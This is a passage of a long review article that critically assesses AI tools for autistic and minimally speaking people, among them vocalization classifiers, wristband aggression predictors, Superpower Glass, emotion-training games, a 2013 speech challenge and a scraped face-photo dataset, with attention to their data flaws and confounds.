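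Families could add up to four labels from a list of 25, such as "help" or "yes", choosing only those for which the person had a recognisable sound. Some of these extra labels are very rare, with only 20 "bathroom" sounds from one man, seven "tablet" sounds from one girl and four "hunger" sounds from another girl in the database. A substitute carer might need these labels, but four examples are too few to train a model.

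When a boy made a sound and gestured towards a cup, for example, his mother would tap "request", then tap again when the sound ended. People react late, so the researchers could match a sound to a label that began up to 15 seconds after the sound started, or to one that ended no more than three seconds before the sound started. A researcher then listened to every clip and discarded those without a vocal sound.

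On average, one label covered two or three clips, so the 7,077 clips in ReCANVo represent only about 2,400 to 3,500 separate judgements. Relatives labelled sounds only when they had a free moment and felt confident, and the researchers left out all unlabelled sounds. A device in daily use would have to deal with ambiguous sounds too, so test scores on ReCANVo probably overstate how well it would work.

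### The caregiver as the source of labels

The relatives, like parents in other studies, label sounds partly by the situation. They label a scream as frustration if a boy can't have a snack and as dysregulation if he is generally unwell, even if the two screams sound the same.

Johnson and colleagues list three ways in which a label can be wrong: the relative taps the wrong button, the software attaches the label to the wrong sound, or the relative misunderstands the person. A researcher listened to what happened around each sound to find the first two kinds of error. For example, a mother might say that not being able to go outside is frustrating, which would confirm that she meant to tap "frustrated". But her remark and her label both come from her interpretation of her son, so they would agree even if she had misunderstood him.

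Requests are somewhat easier to check, because a boy who is offered a drink and pushes the cup away probably didn't want one. Self-talk can't be checked this way. The people in ReCANVo cannot correct a label in words, and Johnson and colleagues accept that any reading of a sound "remains, at best, an interpretation".

Testing the model doesn't expose a relative's misreadings, because the same person labelled both the training sounds and the test sounds. A second relative who labelled the same moments independently could reveal some of these mistakes, though two parents may share a misunderstanding.

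*Affective ratings of nonverbal vocalizations produced by minimally-speaking individuals* (2022) presents 78,624 ratings by other listeners of how positive and how aroused the ReCANVo sounds seem, which can be compared with the original labels. If strangers hear distress in a sound that a mother labelled as delight, the label is worth checking. It may still be right, because the mother knows her child's habits.

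### One model for each person

Narain and Johnson, in *Nonverbal Vocalizations as Speech*, describe these sounds as highly idiosyncratic. One child may hum when content and another when anxious, so a model trained on the first child's sounds would misinterpret the second's. The MIT researchers therefore trained models for individuals. In *Modeling Real-World Affective and Communicative Nonverbal Vocalizations From Minimally Speaking Individuals* (2022), Narain, Johnson and colleagues sorted the sounds into four or five categories and obtained F1 scores above chance for all eight people. This is encouraging, but with five equally common categories, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.2, so a model that scored 0.3 would beat chance and still be wrong most of the time.

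Dutta, Jayasekara and colleagues (2024), in *A Vocal-Cue Interpreter for Minimally Verbal Individuals*, report results for two of the eight people. They used HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech, and added a small classifier for each person. The F1 score, averaged over the labels, was 0.712 for the man with autism and Down syndrome and 0.582 for an autistic girl aged between 9 and 12. The team chose these two because they had many varied recordings, and dropped every label with fewer than 30 examples. Scores for the other six people might well be lower. Dutta and colleagues suggest that the man's model did better because he had more recordings, but his sounds may also be easier to tell apart.

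Their first models were much more accurate on sounds from recording sessions that also appeared in the training data than on sounds from other sessions. The team believes the models were picking up background noise. If a girl is usually delighted at bath time, for example, a model can associate running water with delight and fail to recognise her delight in the car. To get a fairer test, the team kept some whole sessions out of training. They also tried adding noise to the recordings and removing noise from them.

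Recordings of other people have helped surprisingly little. *Transfer Learning with Real-World Nonverbal Vocalizations from Minimally Speaking Individuals* describes networks first trained on six audio datasets and then adjusted to each of eight people. This worked better than training a network on the person's sounds alone for only two of the eight. The researchers also applied a model trained on acted sounds from speaking people without adjusting it, and its arousal estimates formed only weak groupings.

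A relative of each new user must therefore label sounds, probably for weeks, and may need to repeat the work as the person's sounds change. The family gain little from the finished model because they already understand the person. It would mainly help teachers, nurses and temporary carers.

### Predicting aggression from a wristband

Some researchers use body signals instead of the voice, and aim to warn carers before an autistic child hits someone, self-injures or has a meltdown. An early study by Goodwin and colleagues in 2019 included 20 psychiatric inpatients aged 6 to 17, of whom 85 per cent were minimally speaking. Their models used three minutes of wristband data to predict aggression towards other people in the next minute, with an AUC of 0.71 for a general model and 0.84 for models of individual patients. According to *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents*,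 models that used body signals and movement did better than models that used only the timing of earlier events.

In *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths*, Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues (2023) repeated the work with 70 autistic patients aged 5 to 19 in four American hospitals. Nearly half were minimally speaking. The wristband measured pulse, skin conductance and movement while staff logged every episode in an app. In 497 hours, they recorded 3,983 episodes of self-injury, 2,063 tantrums or meltdowns and 619 attacks on other people. Another eight patients enrolled but could not wear the wristband, often because they disliked how it felt.

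These labels are more certain than ReCANVo's because observers can see whether a child hits someone. When two staff members coded the same episodes, their agreement was between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The main result was an AUC of 0.80 for predicting the behaviour "3 minutes before" it happened. Every 15 seconds, the model estimated whether an episode would happen at any point in the next three minutes, so a correct warning could come anywhere from a few seconds to three minutes ahead.

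The model also used a record of earlier episodes and the time since the last one, which a wristband alone can't provide. At home, a parent would have to log every episode. The AUC of 0.80 comes from patients whose earlier data the model had already used. For new patients, the AUC was 0.77. It fell to 0.73 when the researchers excluded moments during an episode and measured time from the end of the last episode instead of its start. Part of the original score probably reflects how often one outburst follows another.

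Individual models performed less well than they had earlier. When tested on new sessions from the same patient, they reached an AUC of 0.74, slightly below the general model's result for new patients. Half the patients had five sessions or fewer, which is little data for a model of one person.

*Beyond the Outburst* argues that wristbands could reveal distress that observers miss, but results from the aggression models don't yet show that this works. The models' labels record only visible behaviour, so a girl who sat still while deeply distressed would be labelled as if nothing had happened.

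### How many false alarms?

A nurse can't tell from an AUC how often the alarm will go off for no reason, because that depends on the cut-off. Imbiriba and colleagues did not choose a cut-off, because they thought clinicians and caregivers should help decide it. A rough estimate of the false alarm rate is still possible.

Suppose a child wears the wristband for 12 hours and has ten well-separated episodes. The model makes a decision every 15 seconds, or 2,880 in total. Twelve of these fall in the three minutes before each episode, so 120 should be positive and 2,760 negative. Suppose also that the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the moments before an episode and one for all other moments. An AUC of 0.80 then means that their averages are 1.19 standard deviations apart. If the cut-off is at the higher average, the model flags half of the moments before an episode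 and 12 per cent of all other moments.

The table shows this cut-off and two alternatives. Wrong flags would often come in a row, and a well-designed device would merge each run into one alarm. The fourth column is based on an assumed length of three minutes per run.

| Moments before an episode that the model flags | Other moments that it flags | Wrong flags in a day | False alarms if flags come in three-minute runs | Share of flags that are right |
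|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | About 1,000 | 84 | 9% |
| 50% | 12% | About 320 | 27 | 16% |
| 32% | 5% | About 140 | 12 | 22% |

With the middle cut-off, carers would get about 27 false alarms in 12 hours, or more than two an hour. The shorter the runs of wrong flags, the more alarms there would be. With an AUC of 0.77, the figure for new patients, the estimate rises to 34 false alarms. The model would probably give at least one warning before more than half of the episodes, since it has 12 chances before each one.

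The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often episodes occur. For a child who has one episode a day, only about one alarm in 57 would be correct at the middle cut-off. Patients in the study averaged 13 episodes an hour, but a few patients account for much of that average. One had 1,318 of the self-injury episodes, and at least a quarter of patients had none. For a child who self-injures every few minutes, most alarms would be correct, but staff would already be watching for it.

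Whether 27 false alarms are acceptable depends on how people respond to them. Offering a quiet break that the child doesn't need does little harm. If staff crowd around the child or take away an activity, a false alarm could cause the distress they hoped to prevent. People also learn to ignore a device that often gives false alarms.

### Two systems in the news in 2026

Qatar University first showed SafeSignals on World Autism Day in April 2026. The system uses a wearable sensor and sensors in the room to measure heart rate, sweating and movement, look for possible triggers in the surroundings, and alert a carer when stress seems to be rising. *QU team develops AI device to detect distress in autistic kids* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the team has also paired wearable sensors with social robots. In pilot sessions, a robot gently re-engaged children when their stress rose. The team has a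 patent and is looking for commercial partners.

Varghese describes the system as accurate but does not give error rates or the number of children. The closest published evidence seems to be a study by Alban and colleagues, since a researcher named Ahmad Qadeib Alban belongs to the SafeSignals team. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* reports that this study used wristband data from five children and reached 99 per cent accuracy. That figure means little if challenging behaviour was rare, since a model that never predicted it would also be highly accurate. Buyers would need to know how many episodes SafeSignals identifies in children who are new to it, and how many false alarms it raises per day.

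The other system is Kora, an app that New Jersey high school student Shashank Madala built with several fellow students. A parent photographs a child and the app names an emotion. It also has a chatbot, a forum for parents and a place to record what calms the child. *From a Family Challenge to an AI Tool* (INDIA New England News, 2026) reports more than 700 users in 12 countries. *Interpreting Autistic Cues Is Difficult, a Teen Built an App* (Corbley, 2026) describes it as helping hundreds of families.

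The evidence for Kora consists of user numbers and parents' reactions. In an interview with CanvasRebel, Madala says that the night before a demonstration to an autism support group, the app read signs of distress as happiness. The students worked through the night to fix and retest it, and one mother was moved to tears by how well it seemed to read her son. On the website of the Congressional App Challenge, a coding competition that Kora won in its district, the students quote another parent who said they no longer felt they were guessing. A confident answer from the app can remove a parent's doubt even when it is wrong.

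A simple test would be to ask parents to write down what they think their child feels before they see the app's answer, and then count how often the two answers match. This would at least compare the app with people who know the child. It would not settle harder cases, such as the students' example of a smile that might mask anxiety. A single photograph of that smile contains almost nothing the app could use to detect the anxiety.

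## Tools that read other people's emotions or train expression

Wristband alarms and photo apps give carers information about an autistic child, while other tools give their output to the autistic person. Some of these name the emotions of people nearby, such as Superpower Glass from Stanford University, which has been tested in a randomised trial. Others assess the user's own attempts to show an emotion.

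### How Superpower Glass works

The child wears Google Glass, a spectacle frame with a camera, a tiny display and a speaker that sends sound through the skull. The camera films whoever the child is facing and passes the video to a phone. When the software finds a face, a green box lights up at the edge of the child's view. If the software then recognises an expression, the display shows an emoticon and a robotic voice names the emotion. Parents can switch off the voice and watch the recording with the child afterwards.

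The classifier described in *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* (Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) uses histograms of oriented gradients, a method that divides the image of a face into small cells and counts the directions in which brightness changes in each. An open mouth produces a different pattern from closed lips. The program also corrects for the person's neutral face, so that it does not always classify a father with low eyebrows as angry. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, then chooses among eight expressions.

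The researchers trained a general model on seven public collections of labelled faces, most of them posed, and on their own recordings. They then spent about five minutes adapting it to each family member. In simplified form, the adapted model uses the weights that minimise:

Errors on this person's images + λ × Σ (personal weight − general weight)²

The second part penalises departures from the general model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If there are only a few images of a child's mother, her model stays close to the general one. A classmate or shop assistant would have no personal model, so the software is probably less accurate for people outside the family.

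Families can choose among three activities. In "free play", the glasses name expressions during whatever the family is doing. In "capture the smile", the child tries to provoke a particular expression, for instance by telling a joke. In "guess the emotion", which does not use the classifier, a parent acts out an emotion, the child guesses it and the parent records the answer on the phone.

Daniels and colleagues first tried the system with 14 families. On a parent questionnaire about social difficulties, the children's scores improved by about seven points. Eleven children also took a test in which they named 40 expressions acted by a researcher, and their average rose from 28 to 38 correct. But the study had no comparison group, and the researcher who gave the test knew what the team hoped to find. The results also cover only families who kept using the glasses, because five other families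 withdrew before using them at home and the team excluded five more for using them too little.

### The randomised trial

Voss and colleagues (2019) recruited 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, 63 of them boys. All were already receiving applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that teaches skills through structured exercises. A computer assigned 40 of them to use the glasses as well. The other 31 continued with therapy alone for six weeks and could try the glasses afterwards.

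The researchers asked families in the first group to do four 20-minute sessions a week, three with relatives and one with the child's therapist. On average, families used the glasses on 12 of the 24 requested days.

The trial had four primary outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would appear positive by chance. The researchers therefore divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and required a p-value below 0.0125.

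| Primary outcome | Source of the score | Did that person know who had the glasses? | Result after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vineland socialisation scale, on everyday social skills | Parent's report | Yes | 4.58 points in favour of the glasses, p = 0.005 |
| Social Responsiveness Scale, on social difficulties | Parent's questionnaire | Yes | Favoured the glasses, not significant |
| NEPSY-II affect recognition, using photographs of children's faces | Child's answers to a coordinator | The child did, the coordinator did not | Favoured the glasses, not significant |
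| Emotion Guessing Game, using a live actor's face | Child's answers to a coordinator | The child did, the coordinator did not | Favoured the glasses, not significant |

The Vineland scale has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so the 4.58-point effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. The paper gives 1.62 as the standard deviation of this effect, but it appears to be the standard error, since 4.58 / 1.62 = 2.83, which corresponds to the reported p-value. If so, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 7.8 points. The statistical model implies that the comparison group lost about 1.6 points over the same period, so the children with glasses gained only about three points.

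The clearest improvement therefore rests on reports from parents who knew that their child had received a new treatment. In *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* (Furfaro, 2019), the neuroscientist Rebecca Jones suggested that just seeing a child in the glasses could change how parents perceive the child's behaviour. The Transmitter reports that repeated contact with researchers can strengthen parents' expectation of improvement, and that autistic children's behaviour also fluctuates without treatment. Expectation doesn't fully explain the result, because it should also have improved scores on the other parent questionnaire. A comparison group wearing glasses that gave no emotion cues would have made the result easier to interpret.

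Missing data add to the uncertainty. Furfaro reports that 19 children dropped out before the treatment phase ended and another 16 before follow-up ended, almost half the sample. The main analysis used every available score from all 71 children, which is better than dropping the incomplete cases. But a child who left after the first assessment has only a starting score, which gives no information about change. If families who saw no benefit were more likely to leave, the estimated benefit is too large.

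Six weeks after treatment, the Vineland gain had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Furfaro writes that it had disappeared, which slightly overstates the result. The children named 5.6 more expressions in the guessing game than they had at the start. But the researchers had no comparison scores for this period, and practice on the test may have helped.

The trial's registration gives little protection against choosing outcomes after seeing the data. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces the ClinicalTrials.gov entry, the researchers first submitted it in June 2018, two months after the last visit. The entry lists the photograph test as a secondary outcome, but the paper treats it as primary. The entry also lists the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change, which Daniels and colleagues had proposed using, with an observer unaware of the child's group, to reduce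 the placebo problem. The paper names only two secondary measures, a behaviour checklist and the full Vineland score, and neither improved significantly.

Dennis Wall, the trial's principal investigator, had founded Cognoa, the company with the exclusive licence to sell the therapy. Cognoa announced in February 2019 that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted it "breakthrough status", which speeds up review but is not approval. The psychiatrist Jonathan Green told Furfaro that the study amounted to using science for marketing. His criticism is a good reason to want an independent trial, though it doesn't make the Vineland result false.

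### An accurate classifier and a useful one

In the researchers' own measurement, the software recognised expressions correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight equally common expressions. Families in the trial reported no problems with the classification, but in the pilot ten of the 14 children noticed errors. Six parents said the software's accuracy had led them to make their expressions more obvious. A child who practises on exaggerated faces may learn less about ordinary ones. The 72 per cent also refers to the expression a face displays, which can differ from what the person feels.

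The trial could not show whether this accuracy mattered, because it compared having the glasses with not having them. Families chose "guess the emotion" in about 40 per cent of sessions, and that game does not use the classifier. The children may have benefited from correct emotion cues, from a green light that rewarded them for facing people, or from 20 minutes of play with a parent. Voss and colleagues suggest several of these explanations. They found no clear link between how much children used the glasses and how much they improved, although the trial was probably too small to detect a modest one.

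Researchers could separate the explanations by giving every child the same glasses and changing only the cues. Veeva's *Investigation of mechanisms of action in Superpower Glass* describes another Stanford trial with a similar design, which split 20 participants between a version for facial engagement and one for emotion recognition. With so few participants, the trial could detect only a large difference between the two versions.

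Even a tool that recognised emotions perfectly might not help much. Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Furfaro that most autistic children can recognise emotions but struggle to relate them to the situation and decide what to do. A boy may see that his friend is crying but not know whether to comfort him, fetch an adult or leave him alone, and a sad-face emoticon would not help him decide. An emoticon could help a child who confuses fear with surprise, so a future trial might do better to select children by the difficulty the tool addresses.

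### Games that correct a child's expression

ASC-Inclusion, a European research project, asked children to express emotions as well as recognise them. *The state of play of ASC-Inclusion* (Schuller, Marchi and colleagues, 2014) describes a virtual world with games, video clips and text chat. Software analyses the child's voice, face and gestures through an ordinary microphone and a webcam or depth sensor. In the voice and face games, it compares the child's attempt with a reference expression and gives corrective feedback. For example, if a girl tries to sound happy but varies her pitch less than the reference, such a game can prompt her to vary it more.

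*Real-time Automatic Emotion Recognition from Body Gestures* (2014) describes the project's work on movement. A Microsoft Kinect, a camera that also measures distance, tracks the child's body, and software infers an emotion from features of the movement. In two demonstration games, the child guesses an emotion and then expresses one with the body, with live feedback. The stated goal is to show autistic children how to express themselves better with their bodies in different contexts.

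Software mistakes do more direct harm in this game than in Superpower Glass, because the game may correct a child who has done nothing wrong. In the three-language study by Marchi and colleagues, which Kowallik and Schweinberger reviewed, software had trouble recognising emotions in autistic children's voices, for instance anger in Swedish. The groups were so small that a few unusual voices could account for the differences between languages.

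A Swedish child's angry voice may get a low score because nobody would hear the anger, or because the software misses anger that the child's family would hear at once. If a game responds to the low score by asking the child to try again, its developers are assuming that nobody would hear the anger. Before using such feedback, they would need to ask human listeners, including people who know the child, what they hear in the same recordings.

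A rising game score does not prove that a child has learned anything useful. The child may have learned only how to play the game, so the skill has to be tested with new people in ordinary situations. Trials of other digital training programs give some idea of what to expect. Hamid, Ul Hoque and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 randomised trials with 622 autistic children and adolescents in *Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in the Management of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, based on a literature search in March 2023. Several trials found no improvement in core social communication. Others found gains in narrower skills, including understanding emotions, but many relied on parents who knew which treatment their child had received.

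Two of those trials illustrate the contrast. FindMe, an iPad app for young children, produced no significant difference in observed social communication among 54 children. CONTACT, a computer program that teaches adolescents to handle conflicts, raised scores on a negotiation questionnaire by 4.8 points, with no change in the comparison group, and the gain was still present a month later. Ten of the 35 comparison participants had dropped out, compared with none of the 36 who used the program. The CONTACT result fits Kasari's view that it is more useful to teach people how to decide what to do, though one trial on a different age group isn't enough to confirm it.

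### EMooly

*EMooly* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent tablet game that involves an adult in the training. It combines stories with face-copying and search activities. A child scans a favourite object, such as a mug, and chooses a cartoon animal and one of seven emotions. GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, writes a short story that includes all three. The adult reads the story with the child and can ask for an easier or harder version.

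Next, the adult makes the matching face for the camera and the child copies it, while software labels both expressions. The child then looks for the right cartoon face among several that the tablet's screen shows floating around the room. The game ends with questions that relate the emotion to the child's own life.

Lyu and colleagues tested EMooly with 24 autistic children (21 boys and three girls, average age six) at two special education centres. Half used EMooly and half worked through slides with the same cartoon characters and stories from the same language model. Each child attended one session of about 40 minutes, with a ten-question quiz before and after. The accompanying "caregivers" were mostly centre staff, with an occasional parent or guardian, so the study gives little evidence of how families would manage at home.

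| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMooly (12 children) | 4.83 | 6.33 | +1.50 |
| Slides (12 children) | 5.42 | 5.00 | −0.42 |

The difference of 1.9 points is statistically significant (p = 0.015), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.4. Excluding one child in the EMooly group who gained six points reduces the difference to 1.5 points, which is still significant.

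It is less clear what the children learned, because the quiz asked them to pick out emotions on cartoon animals, which they had just practised, and nobody tested them with human faces or on another day. Lyu and colleagues suggest that children in the slide group may have lost interest, which could explain their lower second scores. In that case, part of EMooly's advantage reflects the children's attention during the quiz. The experiment also compared two complete packages, so it can't show whether the stories, the copying game or the search game made the difference.

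The accompanying adults rated EMooly well above the slides, but they knew which version they had used. Three specialists rated 56 of the generated stories for suitability, with a median of 5.5 out of 7. Stories about fear scored lowest, at 4.5. In some of these, the character is afraid because of losing a belonging, and one specialist objected that this doesn't naturally frighten people. A child who took such a story literally could learn a misleading rule about when people are afraid.

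### Should children learn to make the expected face?

Critics object that these tools treat the non-autistic way of showing emotion as correct and teach autistic children to imitate it. *Wearable Technology for Autism*, an article by the software company The Access Group, cites a 2020 review by Williams and Gilbert which found that 90 per cent of studies of wearables for autism treated autistic traits as deficits to fix. Only 10 per cent of the technologies helped with things like sensory regulation or communication. These figures reflect researchers' aims and don't measure harm to users, but they show how few of the studies started from a different idea of what autistic people might want.

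The objection applies more strongly to ASC-Inclusion and EMooly's copying game than to Superpower Glass, which does not train the wearer's facial expressions. A child who learns to smile on request may also learn to smile when unhappy. That is a form of masking, or hiding autistic behaviour to appear non-autistic, and it would make the child's distress harder for a parent to notice. Superpower Glass still encourages eye contact, which some autistic people find uncomfortable. It also leaves all the work of understanding to the autistic child, whereas Milton's double empathy argument implies that the other family members have something to learn too.

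Developers point to the involvement of autistic children in design. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* describes sessions in which autistic children and their parents helped shape Superpower Glass. Those sessions explored possible interfaces, which gave participants less influence than deciding whether the tool should teach facial expressions at all. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that copying an expression may not produce the feeling and present the exercise as pretend play that helps children understand emotions.

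The children who used the tools were often positive. All 14 in the Superpower Glass pilot enjoyed the games, and 12 said they would like to use the glasses in social settings outside the home. A child who tried EMooly wanted to play again and most liked finding the expressions. But Green told Furfaro that the dropouts and low use in the later trial were a hint that some children disliked the glasses. Enjoyment also doesn't answer the objection, because a child can enjoy a game without being able to judge its long-term effect on how they express themselves.

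Learning conventional expression can be useful. Alkhaldi and colleagues found that people who were harder to read made a worse impression on strangers, and an autistic adult may reasonably want to avoid that at a job interview. One trial in the review by Hamid and colleagues tested VidCoach, an app that teaches interview skills through video examples. The young people who used it improved their ratings from employers and fidgeted less. But fidgeting can be soothing, and Lyu and colleagues recommend that future games make room for it, so fidgeting less counts as progress only if the person wanted to stop.

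A tool could respect that choice by describing how others are likely to react instead of marking an expression right or wrong. For example, it could show a teenager "Many listeners would hear this as angry", which they can use or ignore, rather than "try again", which implies that their voice is the problem. Developers would still need to check the first message against how real listeners react.

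## High scores from flawed data: a speech challenge and a set of face photographs

Software that classifies people as autistic or non-autistic often gets much higher scores than software that tracks their emotions. One reason is that a diagnostic classifier can use differences in how researchers collected the two groups' data. Two widely used datasets contain such differences, one of French children's speech and one of photographs of children's faces.

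### The 2013 speech challenge

The Autism Sub-Challenge was one of four competitions at Interspeech, a speech research conference, in 2013. Schuller and colleagues supplied 2,542 short recordings of 99 French-speaking children aged 6 to 18. The children listened to and imitated 26 sentences, including statements, questions, commands and exclamations, with rising, falling and other intonation.

| Group | Children | Boys | Recordings | Recordings in the test set | Children in the test set (estimate) |
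|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 64 | 52 | 1,651 | 542 | 21 |
| Autism | 12 | 10 | 307 | 99 | 4 |
| PDD-NOS | 10 | 9 | 247 | 75 | 3 |
| Specific language impairment | 13 | 10 | 337 | 104 | 4 |

The estimates in the last column assume 26 recordings per child. PDD-NOS (pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified) was a diagnosis for children with autistic traits who did not meet the full criteria for autism. The DSM-5 merged it into autism in 2013. Children with specific language impairment have trouble with language that hearing loss or low general ability does not explain.

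Teams could sort the recordings into these four groups or into just two, typical and atypical. The atypical group included the 13 children with language impairment, who supplied 38 per cent of its recordings. Labelling these children atypical counted as correct even though they weren't autistic, so a model's score on the two-group task doesn't measure how accurately it detects autism.

To set a baseline for the teams to beat, the organisers calculated the 6,373 ComParE features for each recording and trained a linear support vector machine, giving extra weight to the smaller groups. On the test set, the model's unweighted average recall (UAR) was 90.7 per cent for two classes and 67.1 per cent for four, where guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent.

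The competition guarded well against some kinds of error. No child appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets. The organisers also kept the test labels secret and allowed each team only five attempts, so teams could not keep adjusting a model until it suited the test children.

Even so, the four-class result depends on very few children. With four children in a group, getting all of one child's recordings right instead of wrong raises the UAR by about six points. The baseline reached 52.4 per cent on the development set. Two or three children could account for the whole difference between that and the test result, although the final model also had more training data.

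The four-class model can also do the two-class task if all three clinical labels count as "atypical", and its UAR on that task was 92.6 per cent. Together with the four-class score, this implies that the model put only 56 to 61 per cent of the clinical recordings in the correct group, averaged over the three groups. It separated typical children from the rest well but often confused the clinical groups with each other. Real differences in speech could produce this pattern, but so could a difference in where the typical children were recorded.

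### Schools, clinics and silence

Schuller and colleagues name two hospital departments in Paris as the source of the recordings. But Bone, Chaspari and colleagues (2013), in *Classifying Language-Related Developmental Disorders from Speech Cues*, point out that the clinical groups were recorded in clinics, while the typically developing children were recorded in school classrooms. Ringeval and colleagues had used the recordings in 2011 but concentrated on intonation, which depends less on the room. The challenge's 6,373 features also included many measures of loudness and the spectrum, which a room can easily change.

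Bone and colleagues heard a distinct echo in the recordings of the typical children. They could not measure the echo directly, so they tested what a model could learn from different parts of the sound. The table gives their results on the development set.

| Information given to the model | UAR, two classes | UAR, four classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% | 25% |
| Baseline features | 92.8% | 51.7% |
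| Average spectrum, 0–400 hertz | 79.7% | 51.4% |
| Average spectrum, 400–8,000 hertz | Not given | 34% |
| Spectrum below 400 hertz, detected silence only | Not given | 41% |
| Total length of the recording | 61.4% | 29.6% |
| Pitch pattern | 64.1% | 32.0% |
| Duration pattern | 69.9% | 39.5% |
| Pitch and duration patterns | 73.4% | 38.0% |

For the average spectrum, the researchers calculated how much of each recording's energy lay at each frequency. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each group's training recordings, then assigned each new recording to the group whose distribution matched it best. This simple method used only sound below 400 hertz and came close to the baseline on the four-class task.

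Much of what makes speech intelligible lies above 400 hertz. A traditional telephone line removes most sound below 300 hertz, and callers still understand each other. If the model were detecting unclear speech, the higher frequencies should have helped it more, but they gave a UAR of only 34 per cent.

However, sound below 400 hertz also includes the pitch of the voice. The spectrum for the typical children had peaks near 230 and 460 hertz. A child's voice at 230 hertz has its next overtone at 460, so these peaks could come from the children's voices instead of the room. The clinical groups would also have more energy at low frequencies if they included more teenage boys whose voices had broken. Schuller and colleagues give only the overall age range, so readers can't check this. Sex is a less likely explanation, since boys made up 81 per cent of the typical group and 83 per cent of the clinical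 groups.

The test on silence largely removes the voice. Bone and colleagues used speech recognition software to match each recording to the sentence the child was imitating, and this also marked the stretches without speech. A model given only the low frequencies of these stretches scored 41 per cent on four classes. A gap between words should contain little information about autism, but it also contains background noise, electrical hum and the end of any echo.

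This is good evidence of a difference between the recordings, but it isn't conclusive. The software got 36 per cent of speech sounds wrong when it worked without the text, so some of the "silence" may contain speech or breathing. Editing had also removed false starts and noises from the recordings, and could have differed between groups. The small number of children adds uncertainty. A model that picked one answer at random for each child and used it for all of that child's recordings would reach 41 per cent about one time in 15. That is an extreme case, but any tendency to give the same answer for all of a child's recordings makes the result less certain.

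None of these tests shows that the baseline used the room to make its predictions, so Bone and colleagues looked at which of its features were most strongly related to the typical and atypical labels. Six of the top ten features in the training set were also in the top ten for the development set, and all six described loudness, energy or changes in the spectrum. Two measured levels that the sound exceeded three-quarters of the time. These levels depend heavily on the quiet parts of a recording, and background noise and echo can raise them.

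The researchers also built their own set of spectral features. Five of these gave a UAR of 92.7 per cent on two classes, and seven gave 62.4 per cent on four. They had chosen these features because they performed well on the development set, so both figures are probably too high. For the competition, they combined this model with four others and scored 60.2 per cent on the four-class test, below the organisers' baseline.

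### What remains without the room

Bone and colleagues then tried measurements that the recording room should affect less. Their software divided each sentence into speech sounds and recorded how long each sound lasted and how its pitch moved. They used the median values from typical children in the training set as a template for each sentence, then gave the model measures of how far each new recording departed from it. For example, if most typical children lengthened the last syllable of a question, a child who did not would depart from the template.

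Pitch and duration together gave a UAR of 73.4 per cent on two classes. This suggests the groups really imitated the sentences differently. But an echo can blur the boundaries between sounds or disturb the pitch measurements, so the room could still have affected the result. Younger children also tend to speak more slowly, and the analysis did not adjust for age.

The difference between 92.8 and 73.4 per cent does not measure the room's effect either, because the baseline could also use voice quality and pronunciation, which may really differ between the groups. A fair test would record every child in the same room with the same microphone.

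The 73.4 per cent figure also does not measure how well pitch and duration identify autism, because the atypical class still includes the children with language impairment. Bone and colleagues had found one sentence in which the autistic children's average pitch pattern clearly differed from the typical one, but their results as a whole did not show such a clear difference.

### The face photographs

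In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children from the internet and put them on Kaggle, a website owned by Google where people share data for machine learning. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, the set contained more than 2,900 photographs, half labelled autistic and half non-autistic. Dozens of research teams trained neural networks to reproduce these labels.

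Many of the autistic group's photographs came from websites about autism. *Improved Transfer-Learning-Based Facial Recognition Framework to Detect Autistic Children* also mentions Facebook pages, and notes that the pictures varied in quality, size and angle. *Application of artificial intelligence in modern healthcare for diagnosis of autism* describes the other group's images as "randomly retrieved from web searches". The two groups' photographs therefore came from different kinds of website, much as the French children came from clinics and schools. A charity's website may favour family snapshots, while a general search may return more professional portraits. A network could then classify many photographs by their style.

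Cropping the pictures to the face may not solve this problem. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) reports that a trained network could identify, with high accuracy, which of several collections a face photograph came from. The paper attributes this to differences between the collections in resolution, cropping, lighting, background texture and compression. A network trained to detect autism could use the same clues if they differ between the autistic and non-autistic photographs.

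Sex is another clue. *Towards Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children With Autism* (Salhi, Qbadou and colleagues, 2022) reports about three boys for every girl in the photographs of autistic children, but nearly equal numbers in the others. A rule that called every boy autistic and every girl non-autistic would be right for 75 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, giving an accuracy of 62.5 per cent without any information about autism. Salhi and colleagues used the photographs to train a robot to decide whether the child in front of it was autistic.

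A more basic problem is that researchers cannot confirm which children were autistic, because the photographs came without names or medical records. A picture on an autism website might show a non-autistic brother or sister, and a child found through a general search might be autistic. Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at the University of Oxford, told The Transmitter that she was "completely horrified" when she looked at the dataset.

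The children's families probably never agreed to this use of the photographs. Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, told The Transmitter that putting a picture online is not consent to its use in research. When a Kaggle user raised the issue, Piosenka replied that the images were already public and that helping to detect autism early was ethical. But attaching a diagnosis to a public photograph can still harm the child, who could be labelled autistic in copies that the family doesn't know about and cannot remove.

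Alvares thinks it is legitimate to study whether faces and autism are related, because the face and brain develop at around the same time before birth. Researchers would need many photographs taken under controlled conditions, with consent and confirmed diagnoses. Even if they found an average difference, it might be too small to tell whether a particular person is autistic. Alvares and Bishop both say facial features cannot be used to diagnose autism.

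### How the models did on other photographs

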